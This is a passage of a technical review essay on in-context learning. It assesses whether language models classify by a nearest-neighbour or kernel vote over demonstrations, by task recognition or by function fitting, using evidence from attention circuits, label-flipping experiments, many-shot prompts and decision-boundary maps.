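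Han and colleagues also found that more than half of the heads with strong attention to labels did not favour the correct ones. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation. They measured separately how strongly each head pushes the output towards the set of possible labels and how strongly it favours the correct label. The heads that most resembled induction heads ranked high on the first measure but only around the middle on the second. A head's attention to labels can therefore serve mainly to establish what kind of answer the prompt calls for, so the attention to labels that Han and colleagues observed is weak evidence of similarity weighting.

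Other heads carry a compact representation of the task itself. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), compared these "function vector" heads with induction heads in 12 language models and found that function vector heads contributed most to learning from demonstrations. To control for overlap, they removed a head of one kind only if it was not in the top 2% by the score for the other kind. Their result covers 19 language tasks together, so models could still use a weighted vote in classification, where the answer is among the shown labels.

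### Changing what the heads match

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, come closest to the test described above. They tested Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts with up to 12 demonstrations, two classes and mostly arbitrary labels. They measured how strongly a model favoured the correct label by its margin, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. The unit is the nat, and a drop of one nat divides the odds of the correct label by about 2.7.

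Their method compares pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and copies selected internal vectors from one into the other. In Qwen3-4B, two such pairs separated the matching from the copying:

- Exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the answer. Copying only the value vectors of the label tokens, in nine of the upper layers, reproduced 86% of the change.
- Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Copying only the key vectors of the label tokens, in the same layers, lowered it by 2.35.

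Each label token therefore carries both the label and the class of the sentence before it. About 90 heads in the upper layers compare that class with the query's and copy the label when the classes match. Removing 20 of these heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads had no measurable effect. Removing any one of these heads alone lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, so a vote rebuilt from one head, as in the GPT-J experiments, would describe only a small part of the process.

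This is good causal evidence that attention weights labels by a learned kind of similarity, at least in this setting. Gao and Gao also found a simple formula for the weights. If $n_m$ of the $N$ demonstrations share the query's class, a head's total attention to their labels is about

$$\frac{n_m e^{L}}{n_m e^{L} + (N - n_m) + r},$$

where $L$ and $r$ are constants for each head and $r$ covers the rest of the prompt. This is a kernel with only two values, $e^L$ for a demonstration of the query's class and 1 for any other. With constants fitted on 12 demonstrations, the formula was within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. It also predicted prompts with one demonstration per class fairly well, but it overestimated attention to the matching labels on prompts with 18. The most selective heads kept about a third of their attention on the first token however many demonstrations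 there were. That need not count against kernel regression, which only concerns how the remaining attention divides among the demonstrations.

Two other findings do depart from kernel regression. With one demonstration per class, Qwen3-4B gave the right label only about 20% of the time, although a nearest-neighbour rule could choose between the labels with that many. Accuracy rose to 60–80% with two per class and 96% with six. When no label repeats, the heads attend mostly to the first token and copy little. Adding the internal signal that normally accompanies repeated labels reduced one head's attention to the first token from 0.91 to 0.37.

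The model also contains about two dozen heads that lower the probability of the most recent label, and removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats. Attention weights are always positive, but a head can transform the content it attends to in a way that lowers a label's probability. Adding up attention weights, as in the reconstruction of GPT-J's answers, misses such effects.

The hardest point to settle is whether closeness to the query matters within a class. When Gao and Gao replaced a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class and length, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats on average. They conclude that only the class affects the answer. But kernel regression also predicts an average change near zero if the new sentence is as likely to be closer to the query as farther away, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

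Better evidence for their view is that, for each task, class information lies along a single direction in the model's internal vectors. The heads would then compare one number per sentence, and two reviews could match closely even if all they shared was being favourable. The models also failed to learn classes that they did not represent in a usable form, such as whether a word has an odd or even number of letters. Writing the class into the label tokens by hand raised accuracy on such tasks from 50% to 71%. The similarity measure therefore depends on distinctions the model acquired in training, and a demonstration may be a near neighbour only in the sense that the model already assigns it to the same class as the query. To test whether any finer similarity matters, one could replace demonstrations with sentences from the same class that are closer to the query or farther from it.

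## Do language models classify text as a nearest-neighbour classifier would?

A simpler test of the neighbourhood account leaves the model's internals alone and compares its answers with those of an actual nearest-neighbour classifier. Narnoli and Surdeanu did this for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on six datasets. For each test text, they used a sentence encoder to find the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar training texts, which became the demonstrations in the model's prompt. Two simple classifiers, k-NN and logistic regression, received the same demonstrations. Logistic regression learns a weight for each word and stood in for methods based on gradient descent. With 10 demonstrations, the accuracies were:

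| Dataset | k-NN | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topic, 4 labels) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| News Category (news topic, 10 labels) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine-written) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
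| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 labels) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SemEval-2019 (sentiment, 4 labels) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so Narnoli and Surdeanu also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts to which both classifiers give the same label, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each classifier uses each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With 10 demonstrations, the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and k-NN was 0.87 on AG News but only 0.09 on AuTexTification. With 20 demonstrations, the kappa on AuTexTification fell to −0.02.

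### How much agreement comes from accuracy alone

A kappa of 0.87 looks like strong evidence that the model behaves like k-NN, but any two accurate classifiers agree often, because both are usually right. Suppose two classifiers each get 88% of texts right on a task with four equally common labels, and their errors are independent and evenly spread. Both are right on $0.88^2 = 77.4\%$ of texts. Each gives any particular wrong label 4% of the time, so they make the same mistake on $3 \times 0.04^2 = 0.5\%$. They therefore agree on 77.9% of texts, and

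$$\kappa = \frac{0.779 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.71.$$

The measured kappa of 0.87 corresponds to agreement on about 90% of texts, so GPT-4o-mini and k-NN agree more often than their accuracy requires. Part of the excess may come from ambiguous or mislabelled test texts, which can lead very different classifiers to the same "mistake". The kappa between k-NN and GPT-4o-mini without demonstrations would show how much of the excess the demonstrations cause.

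On SST-2, the same calculation with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.92 gives a kappa of 0.37, and the measured value was 0.44. On AuTexTification it gives 0.03, close to the measured 0.09. Two classifiers that average the same labels in the same way would agree however inaccurate they were, so the low kappa on AuTexTification indicates that GPT-4o-mini was not averaging labels as the nearest-neighbour classifier does.

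Llama behaved differently on this dataset. On 50 sampled prompts with a single demonstration, its answer matched the demonstration's label every time, while GPT-4o-mini's kappa with k-NN was 0.06. Another test compared each model's answers after ten poor demonstrations with its answers after none. The kappa was 0.96 for GPT-4o-mini, so the demonstrations barely affected its answers, and 0.09 for Llama.

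### A vote over the whole prompt

In this experiment, the sentence encoder picks the neighbours that go in the prompt, and k-NN predicts the most common label among all of them. A language model that always gave the most common label in its prompt would therefore match k-NN perfectly without comparing any texts, so high agreement can't show that a model weights demonstrations by closeness. A better test would include many dissimilar demonstrations and check whether the model follows the few that are close to the query.

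The experiment's prompts in which all the demonstrations have the same label offer a good test, because any version of label averaging can only return that label. On AG News, GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer in about 3 of 494 such prompts with 10 demonstrations. On SST-2 it did so in about 29 of 231, or 13%. These answers fit task recognition, in which the model has already learned to identify positive reviews and can disregard ten misleading examples.

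Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that language models are closer to k-NN than to logistic regression, but the margin is very small. With GPT-4o-mini and 10 demonstrations, their kappas average 0.49 for k-NN and 0.48 for logistic regression across the six datasets, using samples of 50 prompts per dataset. With Llama and 20 demonstrations, logistic regression is ahead, 0.61 to 0.56. Logistic regression also used word counts, while k-NN used neighbours chosen by a neural encoder, so even a clear difference could not be attributed to the learning method alone.

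They also propose that models behave like k-NN when the demonstrations are relevant to the query. Human ratings of relevance correlated with the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and k-NN, reaching $r = 0.795$ with 20 demonstrations. However, this correlation is based on only six points, one per dataset, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.98. For Qwen, with relevance rated by the model itself, the correlation was −0.04. Accuracy could also explain a positive correlation, because relevant demonstrations make k-NN more accurate and accurate classifiers agree more.

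### Where models do better than the vote

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a similar comparison on political texts, with 8 to 20 retrieved demonstrations per prompt. One dataset, Manifesto, has party-platform sentences in 49 categories, and another, BFRS, has reports of political violence in Pakistan in 12 categories. They scored answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false assignments to a category. On the test data, adding demonstrations to category definitions raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.404 to 0.551 on Manifesto and from 0.548 to 0.774 on BFRS. A plain vote of the retrieved labels scored 0.515 and 0.760, which is 75% and 93% of the way from the lower score to the higher one.

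Mishra and colleagues infer that most of the benefit comes from the neighbours' labels. This holds for Mistral-7B but less well for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's score rose from 0.485 to 0.570 on Manifesto and from 0.704 to 0.806 on BFRS, so the same vote among neighbours' labels accounts for only about 35% and 55% of the improvement, respectively.

The models outperformed the neighbours' vote most where the vote was close. In the quarter of Manifesto development texts where the two leading labels were closest in support, the vote was right 29% of the time, Mistral 48% and Llama 49%. When the retrieved labels were unanimous, the vote was right 94% of the time, Mistral 83% and Llama 89%. Mistral must have rejected the unanimous label in at least 11% of these cases and Llama in at least 5%, usually wrongly. The models therefore combine the neighbours' labels with other information, which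 helps when the labels conflict but can hurt when they agree.

### Why similar demonstrations help

Each of the three accounts can explain why choosing demonstrations similar to the query helps. On the neighbourhood account, the labels of closer demonstrations are more likely to be right for the query. On the function-fitting account, a simple rule fitted to texts like the query is more likely to hold for the query. On the task recognition account, similar demonstrations help the model recognise the right task and narrow down the possible answers.

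Retrieval can narrow the choice of labels considerably. For Manifesto, which has 49 labels, the eight retrieved demonstrations contained about four different labels on average and included the correct one for 84% of development texts. A model would therefore benefit from retrieval even if it only chose among the labels shown, using its own knowledge of their names. To spread the labels more widely, Mishra and colleagues retrieved two similar examples from each category, 98 in all. Mistral scored 0.513 with these and 0.543 with the 98 most similar examples overall. Covering every label was therefore not the best strategy, but the 98 most similar examples were both closer to the query and more concentrated on a few labels, so either property could explain the higher score.

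Random examples were worse than similar ones in every comparison. With eight random examples, Mistral scored 0.396 on Manifesto, slightly below its score with no examples. On BFRS, 20 random examples raised its score from 0.548 to 0.635, compared with 0.774 for 20 similar ones. Random examples therefore produced more than a third of the gain that similar ones did on BFRS, and the rest depended on similarity.

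Retrieval can also help partly because the retrieved examples come from the same source as the query. When Mishra and colleagues excluded examples from the same party platform as the query, Mistral's Manifesto score fell from 0.551 to 0.483. When they excluded only examples almost identical to the query, the score was 0.549. Many of the useful neighbours shared the subject matter and wording of the query's document, but few were near-copies of the query.

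### Prompts with thousands of demonstrations

Long prompts allow a different test, because they can hold a large part of a training set. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested several models with up to about 2,000 demonstrations. For a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points over five datasets. The extra demonstrations might let the model work out a better boundary between the classes, or they might just make the prompt more likely to contain an example close to the query.

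To distinguish between these explanations, Bertsch and colleagues divided the prompt into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. They reasoned that this restriction should greatly reduce accuracy if the model needed to combine all the demonstrations into one decision boundary. On Banking-77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy with full attention. With the block size fixed at 10 or more, adding blocks raised accuracy sharply. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from finding relevant examples at prediction time.

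The result supports the neighbourhood account, but it doesn't rule out function fitting. For example, one step of gradient descent doesn't require demonstrations to exchange information, because each contributes its own term to the gradient. The restriction also prevents only direct attention. Information can move two blocks further with every layer, so in a prompt of 1,000 demonstrations split into 20 blocks, it could cross the prompt in about ten layers.

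Other results in the same work conflict with a plain weighted average. With blocks of fewer than 10 demonstrations, accuracy was close to zero, although a kernel method does not need examples to interact. This may be partly because the models had never processed text under such a restriction. The effect of demonstration order is harder to reconcile with a weighted average. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, a dataset with 151 labels, by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. A weighted average with fixed distances would have given the same answers, because the examples and their labels had not changed. The researchers suggest that the model needs differently labelled demonstrations near each one to represent it well. If so, the distances depend on the rest of the prompt.

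### Why selection matters less in long prompts

Choosing demonstrations by their similarity to the query helps less as the prompt includes more of them. On Banking-77, Bertsch and colleagues found that demonstrations sharing words with the query beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt had one demonstration and by 4.9 points when it had 1,500.

The neighbourhood account predicts this decline, because a large random sample contains near neighbours anyway. The Banking-77 training set has 10,003 examples. Ten random ones include at least one of the 20 nearest to a given query about 2% of the time, and 1,500 random ones do so about 96% of the time. If attention gives distant examples very little weight, the other demonstrations do little harm. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) applies this by combining a few demonstrations similar to the query with a large,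 fixed set of random ones, which can be processed once and reused. In long prompts, random demonstrations fill the remaining space nearly as well as similar ones.

However, the advantage of selecting demonstrations by similarity can disappear sooner than this argument suggests. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. With 64 demonstrations, choosing by similarity was significantly better than choosing at random in only 5 of 54 cases. In a pool the size of Banking-77's, 64 random examples would include at least one of the 20 nearest to the input only about 12% of the time.

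This is less of a problem for the neighbourhood account if "near" means "in the same class", as Gao and Gao's experiments suggested. Even with 77 equally common classes, 64 random examples include at least one from the query's class 57% of the time, and with only a handful of classes they almost always do. Most of the 54 cases are also poor tests of label averaging, because they involved translation, summarisation or reasoning. Similarity made a significant difference in three of the 15 classification cases.

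Another explanation in the same work is that 64 examples already represent the whole dataset. In most of the datasets, the examples' vectors enclosed over 80% as much volume as all the data did. But examples can enclose a query without being close to it. For instance, the inputs 0 and 3 enclose 1.5, but both are far from it.

Careful selection of demonstrations can still improve accuracy in fairly long prompts. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tests Qwen2.5-72B with demonstrations chosen by their effect on a model's gradients instead of their similarity to the query. On the sentence-implication task MNLI, accuracy was 77.3% with 128 demonstrations chosen this way and 61.6% with 128 random ones. The gains were generally smaller with 1,024 demonstrations. A method that doesn't look for the query's neighbours can therefore improve on random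 selection, which we would not expect from the neighbourhood account alone.

### Random labels

The best-known evidence against label averaging is a 2022 finding by Sewon Min and colleagues that replacing the demonstrations' labels with random ones hardly lowered accuracy. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced this result. If two labels are equally likely and unrelated to the texts, averaging them gives the right answer only half the time, however well the model measures similarity. The model must therefore get the answer from something other than the pairing of texts and labels.

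A smaller share of wrong labels is much less informative. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* also tested models after giving some demonstrations the outputs of others. Performance held up well while fewer than about 25% were wrong, then declined. A neighbour vote would tolerate that many wrong labels too. With two possible labels and 15 equally weighted neighbours, each with a 25% chance of being mislabelled, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time.

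Task recognition explains the random-label result because a model can identify the task from the texts, the format and the set of labels, even when the texts have the wrong labels. In 2023, Jane Pan and colleagues separated this ability from "task learning", in which a model learns from the demonstrations which texts go with which labels. Yang and colleagues tested the distinction by switching off attention heads in Llama3-8B. Removing the 3% of heads most involved in recognising the label set reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the 3% most involved in choosing the correct label lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

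Liu's own experiments show how much the set of labels matters. In one task, six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. After eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Label averaging predicts this drop, because "cat" is the only label available. The drop also fits a version of task recognition in which the prompt determines the possible answers and the model uses stored knowledge to choose among them. When eight labels are chosen at random from two options, they are all the same in fewer than 1% of prompts, so random labels nearly always leave both answers available.

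Two further results fit this second explanation. When Liu gave Qwen3-8B seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, the model classified 42% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with none when all eight labels were "cat". A majority vote would have misclassified every dog description in both cases. Liu also decoded the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B as if they were its final output. After eight "cat" labels, the middle layers favoured "dog" almost every time and the upper layers then reversed the answer, so the model had apparently computed the right answer before the shown labels overrode it.

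These models followed unanimous labels more closely than GPT-4o-mini did on SST-2. Size and training may both contribute to the difference. Liu found that putting the prompt in a chat format reduced the effect in one instruction-tuned model, though the result varied between model families.

The effect of random labels can vary by task, even for the same model. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a similar test on two models that process audio. Shuffling the demonstrations' labels left accuracy on recognising emotions about the same but made speech transcription noticeably worse.

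### Flipped labels

Flipping labels distinguishes the accounts more clearly than randomising them, because the demonstrations then follow a consistent but unusual rule. Suppose every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". If a model averages labels with weights that depend only on the texts, swapping the labels throughout the prompt swaps its answer, so its accuracy, judged by the usual meaning of the labels, should fall from 92.5% to 7.5%. If the model relies purely on task recognition, its accuracy should stay at 92.5%.

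In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) ran this test on eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the two-label tasks with eight demonstrations. Task recognition predicts that accuracy will not change from the first column of figures, while label averaging predicts the figures in the last column.

| Dataset | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Flipped labels, predicted by averaging |
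|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5 | 47.4 | 7.5 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 93.7 | 48.4 | 6.3 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 66.8 | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 64.6 | 44.7 | 35.4 |
| QQP (same question?) | 78.4 | 71.6 | 21.6 |

Neither prediction holds in general. On sentiment, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time, which could mean that the two influences were evenly balanced or that the model was guessing. On QQP, it came close to what task recognition predicts. Its accuracy without demonstrations was 40.6%, and demonstrations with flipped labels raised it by 31 points, so they must have helped in some way other than by supplying the right labels.

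Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations cannot override what labels mean to models of this size, citing an "override rate" of zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its flipped version. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracies show that the demonstrations partly overrode the labels' usual meanings. The prompts also included an instruction to classify texts in the usual way, which worked against the flipped demonstrations.

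Results also vary in other recent tests. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models relying on demonstrations alone struggled badly with flipped yes-or-no answers, and that fine-tuning, which changes the weights, helped considerably. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, all the models learned flipped labels from the prompt, and those built on attention improved most with more demonstrations. The number of demonstrations may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped sentiment labels for financial news but needed many more demonstrations to do so than to adopt a persona.

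The number of classes may also matter. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which covers illicit advertising detection, flipped or meaningless labels eventually worked as well as the original ones when there were two classes. With many classes, meaningful names such as "gambling" were consistently better than abstract labels, as one would expect if models use their prior knowledge of the categories.

Mishra and colleagues measured most directly how far the labels of near neighbours determine the answer. They kept the retrieved texts and their order fixed and swapped two labels, such as "protest" and "rally", throughout the demonstrations. Under label averaging, every answer that had been one of the two labels should change to the other. With demonstrations alone, 45–70% of these answers changed for Mistral and 69–89% for Llama-3.3-70B, depending on the dataset. The labels had a strong causal effect,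 especially in the larger model, but many answers did not change.

The effect was weaker when the prompt also defined the categories in the usual way. For Llama, the share of answers that changed fell from 71% to 9% on Manifesto, but only from 89% to 79% on BFRS. The prompts with definitions also listed the available labels, so the definitions may not account for the whole drop. The demonstrations had the same texts and labels in both kinds of prompt, and a model that only averaged those labels would have changed its answer every time.

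## Do a language model's predictions change smoothly as its input changes?

Swapping labels tests how a model uses the outputs in its prompt. The neighbourhood account also requires nearby inputs to have similar outputs. Discussions of this point often run together three different claims about continuity:

1. The true mapping is continuous, so inputs that are close enough have similar correct outputs. This is a claim about the task.
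2. The network is a continuous function of its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at its input. This is a claim about the architecture.
3. The network's predictions vary slowly enough for a nearby example to be a useful guide to the query. This depends on the trained weights and on how near the examples are, so it has to be measured.

The second claim does not imply the third. Suppose a model gives a label the probability

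$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1000(x - 0.5)}}.$$

This function is continuous everywhere, but it rises from 0.007 at $x = 0.495$ to 0.993 at $x = 0.505$, so the model's answer at one input can be a poor estimate of its answer at another only 0.01 away. A continuous model can also be too flat. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, the outputs of small transformers stopped rising at boundary values while the true function kept rising.

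### How steep a continuous network can be

Stacking layers can make a network very steep. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) gives the standard argument. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L_f$ and $g$ has $L_g$, then

$$\lVert g(f(x)) - g(f(x'))\rVert \le L_g\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \le L_g L_f \lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The layers' bounds multiply, so if each of 32 layers at most doubles distances, the combined bound is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. Real networks may increase distances by far less than this, but such a loose bound does not support the third claim.

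The output of a single attention layer can also change quickly with its input. Suppose a layer has three one-number tokens, $x$, $R$ and $-R$, and the first attends to all three with scores equal to the products $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot R$ and $x \cdot (-R)$. At $x = 0$ the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in $x$ moves weight from $-R$ to $R$, and the output changes at a rate of $(2R^2 + 1)/3$, which is 1 for $R = 1$ and 67 for $R = 10$. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) uses the same kind of configuration to prove that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

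Self-attention has a Lipschitz constant over any bounded set of inputs, meaning there is a limit to how much its output can change relative to a change in its input (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). Transformers keep these inputs bounded by normalising their vectors before or after each attention layer. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove that, for bounded inputs, the constant grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ with the number of tokens $n$. On ordinary text, they measured growth of about $n^{1/4}$ in BERT and GPT-2, so making a text 16 times as long would about double a layer's constant. These figures describe one layer's response to the worst small change in all its input vectors, and don't measure how far a model's final answer moves when one word changes.

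### Giving words a distance

Training tends to give words with similar uses similar embeddings, so "glad" ends up near "happy". Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, build a statistical model of text on this idea. The probability that $w$ is the next word is proportional to

$$\exp\left(g(\text{recent words})^\top \phi_1(w) + h(\text{recent words})^\top \phi_2(w)\right),$$

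where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are embeddings, and $g$ and $h$ depend on the recent words only through their embeddings. The function $g$ is the same for every document and covers general regularities, such as "the weather was" preceding "nice" more often than "cat". The function $h$ changes from document to document, so that "beer" becomes more likely in a story set in a bar.

Kong and colleagues assume that both functions, $g$ and $h$, satisfy a Hölder condition, which limits how fast they change with the embeddings. "I am very glad to" and "I feel really happy to" should then have similar continuations. Without such an assumption, a predictor can use only exact repetitions, which are rare. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a document of 10,000 words contains a given pair 0.000004 times on average. Smoothness allows the predictor to use near matches as well. In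 the proof, a transformer estimates $h$, the part specific to the document, with a Nadaraya–Watson average over the document so far. It learns $g$ in training and stores it in its weights.

The part of the error that comes from estimating $h$ shrinks with the document's length $T$ like

$$T^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + (m-1)r)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the Hölder exponent (at most 1), $m$ is the dimension of the embedding $\phi_2$ and $r$ is the number of recent words that $h$ depends on. With $\alpha = 1$, $m = 3$ and $r = 2$, halving this error takes a document 8 times as long. With $m = 50$ it takes one about a quadrillion times as long, so the result is useful only if context varies along very few dimensions.

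The analysis assumes smoothness and works out its consequences, so it is not evidence that text is smooth. Kong and colleagues point out that the assumption rules nothing out for a fixed vocabulary, because a smooth function can pass through any values at finitely many points if it is steep enough. The assumption is a real restriction only if the limit on steepness stays the same as the vocabulary grows. They also say the model is not meant for generating text. Its functions are bounded, so it can't make most words as improbable as they are in real sentences.

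### One word, opposite labels

The film reviews "The film was good" and "The film was not good" differ by one word but need opposite labels. If the labels are +1 and −1 and an embedding places the reviews 0.1 apart, any function that labels both correctly has a Lipschitz constant of at least 20. If another embedding places them 2 apart, a constant of 1 is enough for this pair. Whether the true mapping varies slowly therefore depends on the chosen distance. An embedding that separates the two reviews has already done much of the classification before any averaging begins.

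Longer texts make the problem worse for distances that count differing words. *Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) considers lists of statements of the form "this object is blue" or "this object is not blue". One "not" makes "Every object is blue" false, however long the list is, so changing one statement in a list of 1,000 can reverse the answer.

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that transformers have difficulty responding to small changes in long prompts. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a threshold $\delta$, the same for all prompt lengths, such that if two prompts of equal length with the same last token differ in at most a share $\delta$ of their tokens, the model's output probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem applies to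 text generators whose position codes stay bounded, which includes the most common designs. Roughly, attention spreads its weight over so many tokens that a small share of them cannot move the average far. This continuity causes errors when changing one "blue" to "red" in a long enough list reverses the correct answer, because the model's answers to the two lists must be almost the same.

The theorem does not specify how small $\delta$ is, so Pasten and colleagues also tested models on practical prompts. They took 100 Python functions and changed one token in each to create a syntax error, for example by replacing "=" with "for". Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer about whether the code would compile in 21% of the pairs, while Phi-4 never changed its answer. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family were more sensitive than smaller ones. The results fit the theorem, but a model that is bad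 at checking syntax would also give the same answer to both versions.

### Maps of class boundaries

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped the answers of seven models over a two-dimensional input space. The models ranged from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Llama to GPT-4o. Each demonstration was a pair of numbers such as "64 24" with a label such as "Bar". The two classes formed either clusters that a straight line could separate, a small circle inside a larger one, or two interlocking half-moons. The researchers then asked for the label of each point on a 50 × 50 grid in a separate query, making 2,500 queries per map.

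With 128 demonstrations, all the mapped models had irregular boundaries between classes, even when a straight line separated the classes. Small changes in the input numbers could change the predicted label, and some maps had fragments of one class inside the other's region. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their maps were not smoother. Increasing the demonstrations from 8 to 256 also improved accuracy but did not remove the fragments.

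The irregular maps are evidence against averaging over a wide neighbourhood, which would give a smooth boundary on such data. They are less clearly evidence against copying the nearest demonstration's label, since that also produces jagged edges. But if the model copied the nearest label, every region with a given label would contain at least one demonstration with that label, so a region without one would rule out copying, at least if "nearest" means nearest by ordinary distance.

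A map of labels can also be fragmented where the underlying probabilities change only slightly. If a model's probability for one of two classes moves back and forth between 0.49 and 0.51, its label changes repeatedly. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests suggests that this happened in places. When they stored Llama-2-7B's weights with 4 bits instead of 8, the labels changed mostly where the two classes had been about equally probable. Some of the irregularity therefore reflects low confidence, and maps of the probabilities are better evidence about the third claim than maps of the labels.

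Fine-tuning Llama models on 1,000 other classification tasks of the same three shapes smoothed their decision boundaries when it changed the attention layers or the token embeddings, but less so when it changed only the final output layer. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on straight-line tasks alone also smoothed its boundaries for circles, half-moons and tasks with three or four classes, but fine-tuning it on the 128 demonstrations left the boundary irregular. Small transformers trained from scratch on classification tasks like these learned smooth boundaries with as few as 100,000 parameters. The architecture can therefore produce smooth predictions, but ordinary language training did not reliably produce them in these models.

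Zhao and colleagues made the decision boundary smoother without any training by choosing the demonstrations differently. They repeatedly found the grid points where the model was least certain, labelled them with an accurate classifier and added them to the prompt. The resulting boundary was smoother than with the same number of random additions. A neighbourhood average would also benefit from the new demonstrations, because they lie where the nearest labels differ.

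### Do number tokens cause the irregular boundaries?

A language model receives numbers as text. The points (64, 24) and (65, 24) are neighbours on the grid, but "64" and "65" are different tokens, and their embeddings need not be close. Retraining the embeddings helped, which suggests that this matters, although retraining the attention layers also helped.

Models can also produce smooth maps from inputs written as number tokens. *how does a blind model see the earth*, a LessWrong post, describes asking models whether points given by latitude and longitude were on land or water. A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters produced large landmasses with smooth outlines, and larger models produced recognisable coastlines. The prompts contained no labelled points, so the knowledge came from the models' weights. Still, the models must have converted the written coordinates into something that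 varied smoothly with position.

A stronger model also did much better with labelled points in the prompt. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixty labelled points from each of 20 two-dimensional tasks and asked it to label a 20 × 20 grid. They compared its answers with those of 252 versions of standard classifiers. The closest matches were nearest-neighbour rules with a small $k$ and Gaussian processes (a kernel method) with short length scales, which make a point's influence fade quickly with distance. These agreed with the model on 91–92% of grid points.

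This is some of the best behavioural evidence for the neighbourhood account in a language model, but accurate classifiers make similar predictions anyway, and a Gaussian process can give some demonstrations negative weight, which a neighbourhood average cannot. Differences in prompting may also partly explain the contrast with the earlier maps. Garnelo and Czarnecki put many grid points in each prompt, so the model could make its answers consistent with each other, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked about one point at a time.

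Garnelo and Czarnecki tested the effect of long numerals by rounding the features of 11 datasets to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places. Accuracy did not change, so they concluded that number tokens do not explain the model's poor results on tables. Because a rounded number is still text, however, the test rules out the length of the numerals as the cause but not the way the model represents them.

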